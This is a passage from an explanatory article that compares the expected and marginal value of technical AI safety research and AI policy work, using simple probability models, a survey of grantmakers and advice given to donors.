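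Technical work and policy can also make each other more valuable, though the example so far treats them as rivals. Suppose the rule is a mandate that raises the chance of adoption from 0.5 to 0.9, so that *r* in the model at the start is 0.8 once the mandate is in force. The chance that a working method is found and adopted is then 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and each point that research adds to the chance of finding one adds 0.9 points to the chance of safety instead of 0.5. With a 0.2 chance of a working method, an effective mandate adds 0.08 to the chance of safety. If research raises that 0.2 to 0.5, the mandate adds 0.20.

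However, the mandate must also pass, survive and be enforced. With a 0.075 chance of all three, its expected contribution is 0.075 × 0.08 = 0.006, less than a tenth of the figure for policy in the first comparison. The earlier figure is higher because it assumed that a successful rule does as much good as a working method in use. That could be true of a rule that makes developers contain their agents or delay a release, but not of one that only requires a method which probably won't exist. People who disagree about policy should therefore ask how a rule is supposed to reduce the danger before they argue about its odds.

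### What the odds leave out

The odds of success don't measure how much good success would do. If an adopted method would remove a third of the risk from AI and an enforced rule would remove two-thirds, the expected reduction in risk is about 3.3 per cent from technical work and 5 per cent from policy. Policy is then the better investment even at the original odds.

A donor or job seeker also needs to know what one more dollar or person would change. Setting aside the size of the benefit, if one more researcher raises the chance of a working method from 0.2 to 0.2001, the chance of success rises by 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005. If fewer people work on the rule, one more policy specialist might raise its chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.3004, which would raise the chance of success by 0.0004 × 0.25 = 0.0001. That is twice as much, although technical work still has the better overall odds.

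People can make this kind of comparison without knowing the ideal level of spending. *When you don't know the optimal answer* makes a similar argument about how society should value AI safety. Its author can't say exactly how much extinction risk is worth accepting for the benefits of superintelligence, but thinks a policymaker only needs to know whether to value safety more or less than at present.

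Personal fit can reverse the result again. Someone three times as effective as the typical new researcher, but only average in policy, would add 0.00015 through research and 0.0001 through policy. Differences in ability this large are plausible, so two people could accept the same estimates and rightly choose different careers. Donors have a related problem, since money achieves little in a field that can't find enough good people to hire.

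### Published estimates

Published estimates of the marginal value of policy and technical work are few and rough. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* makes the most direct comparison. A blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment how various outcomes compared in value with one extra technical researcher graduating from a programme such as MATS, which trains people for alignment research. The blogger kept 50 of the 61 responses. Most of those excluded came from people who had failed a comprehension question.

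The median respondent's answers implied that a researcher was worth as much as $125,000 given to a good grantmaker. The survey also asked about improving American AI policy by five percentage points, which it defined as moving the centre of the range of likely policies from the 50th to the 55th percentile. One commenter observed that respondents had valued this about as highly as $8.1 million for a grantmaker, or 13 technical academics. At $125,000 per researcher, $8.1 million is equivalent to about 65 researchers.

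The commenter thought this absurdly low for a government that can bind all the leading AI companies and has a $6 trillion budget. Another commenter mostly agreed but suggested a defence. Leading AI think tanks were asking for grants of $2 million to $5 million and seemed influential, so $8 million might buy an improvement of that size. If so, the two would be worth about the same.

The survey has other weaknesses. Respondents varied widely, and its author recommended using the results only as a very rough starting point. All the respondents read the same blog, although separating those with policy experience from those with technical experience hardly changed the answers. Another commenter complained that the survey's comparison was unfair, because one kind of policy worker it described was badly underqualified and the other exceptionally well connected. Someone with ordinary experience of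 how government works would have been a fairer match for a trained researcher.

The cost of adding a researcher is also uncertain. One commenter wrote that $100,000, the survey's rounded figure, was four to five times the cost of adding a person to a MATS group. At that lower cost, 65 more researchers would take only $1.3 million to $1.6 million, and policy work would be more cost-effective only if it delivered its five points for less. Others replied that the last person admitted is usually less promising than the typical graduate, and that someone must already have paid for much of that person's training.

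The survey measured how much people value better policy, but not how much money or work it takes to get it, which is what sceptics and advocates mostly disagree about. A donor needs to know both, so even perfect answers to the survey would not be enough.

An early project proposal on the Future of Life Institute's website set out to model the value of extra resources for AI safety under different timelines, with diminishing returns as more people do the same kind of work. It favoured direct safety work if human-level AI was close, and theory and training if it was far away. These principles are reasonable, but the proposal is a plan for producing estimates and doesn't compare research with legislation. Some later models measure the benefit of training programmes in quality-adjusted years of research, a unit that is hard to apply to a law.

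*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* discusses the economist Charles Jones's estimate of how much society should spend. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten, so the title implies that spending should rise more than a thousandfold. One reader asked how the estimate modelled how much risk each dollar removes. Any estimate of ideal spending depends on that number, and even a reliable total would not show how to divide the money between research and policy.

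Some advisers compare technical and policy work for their clients. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, a September 2025 thread, donors discussed why AI safety has no equivalent of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes estimates of what donations achieve. A representative of Longview Philanthropy replied that Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates to assess technical research, recruitment and policy for people who give more than $100,000 a year. GiveWell can start from trials that count how many children survive with and without mosquito nets, but an AI safety adviser has to estimate how much a grant changes the chance of something that has never happened. Two careful advisers could therefore easily reach answers that differ tenfold.
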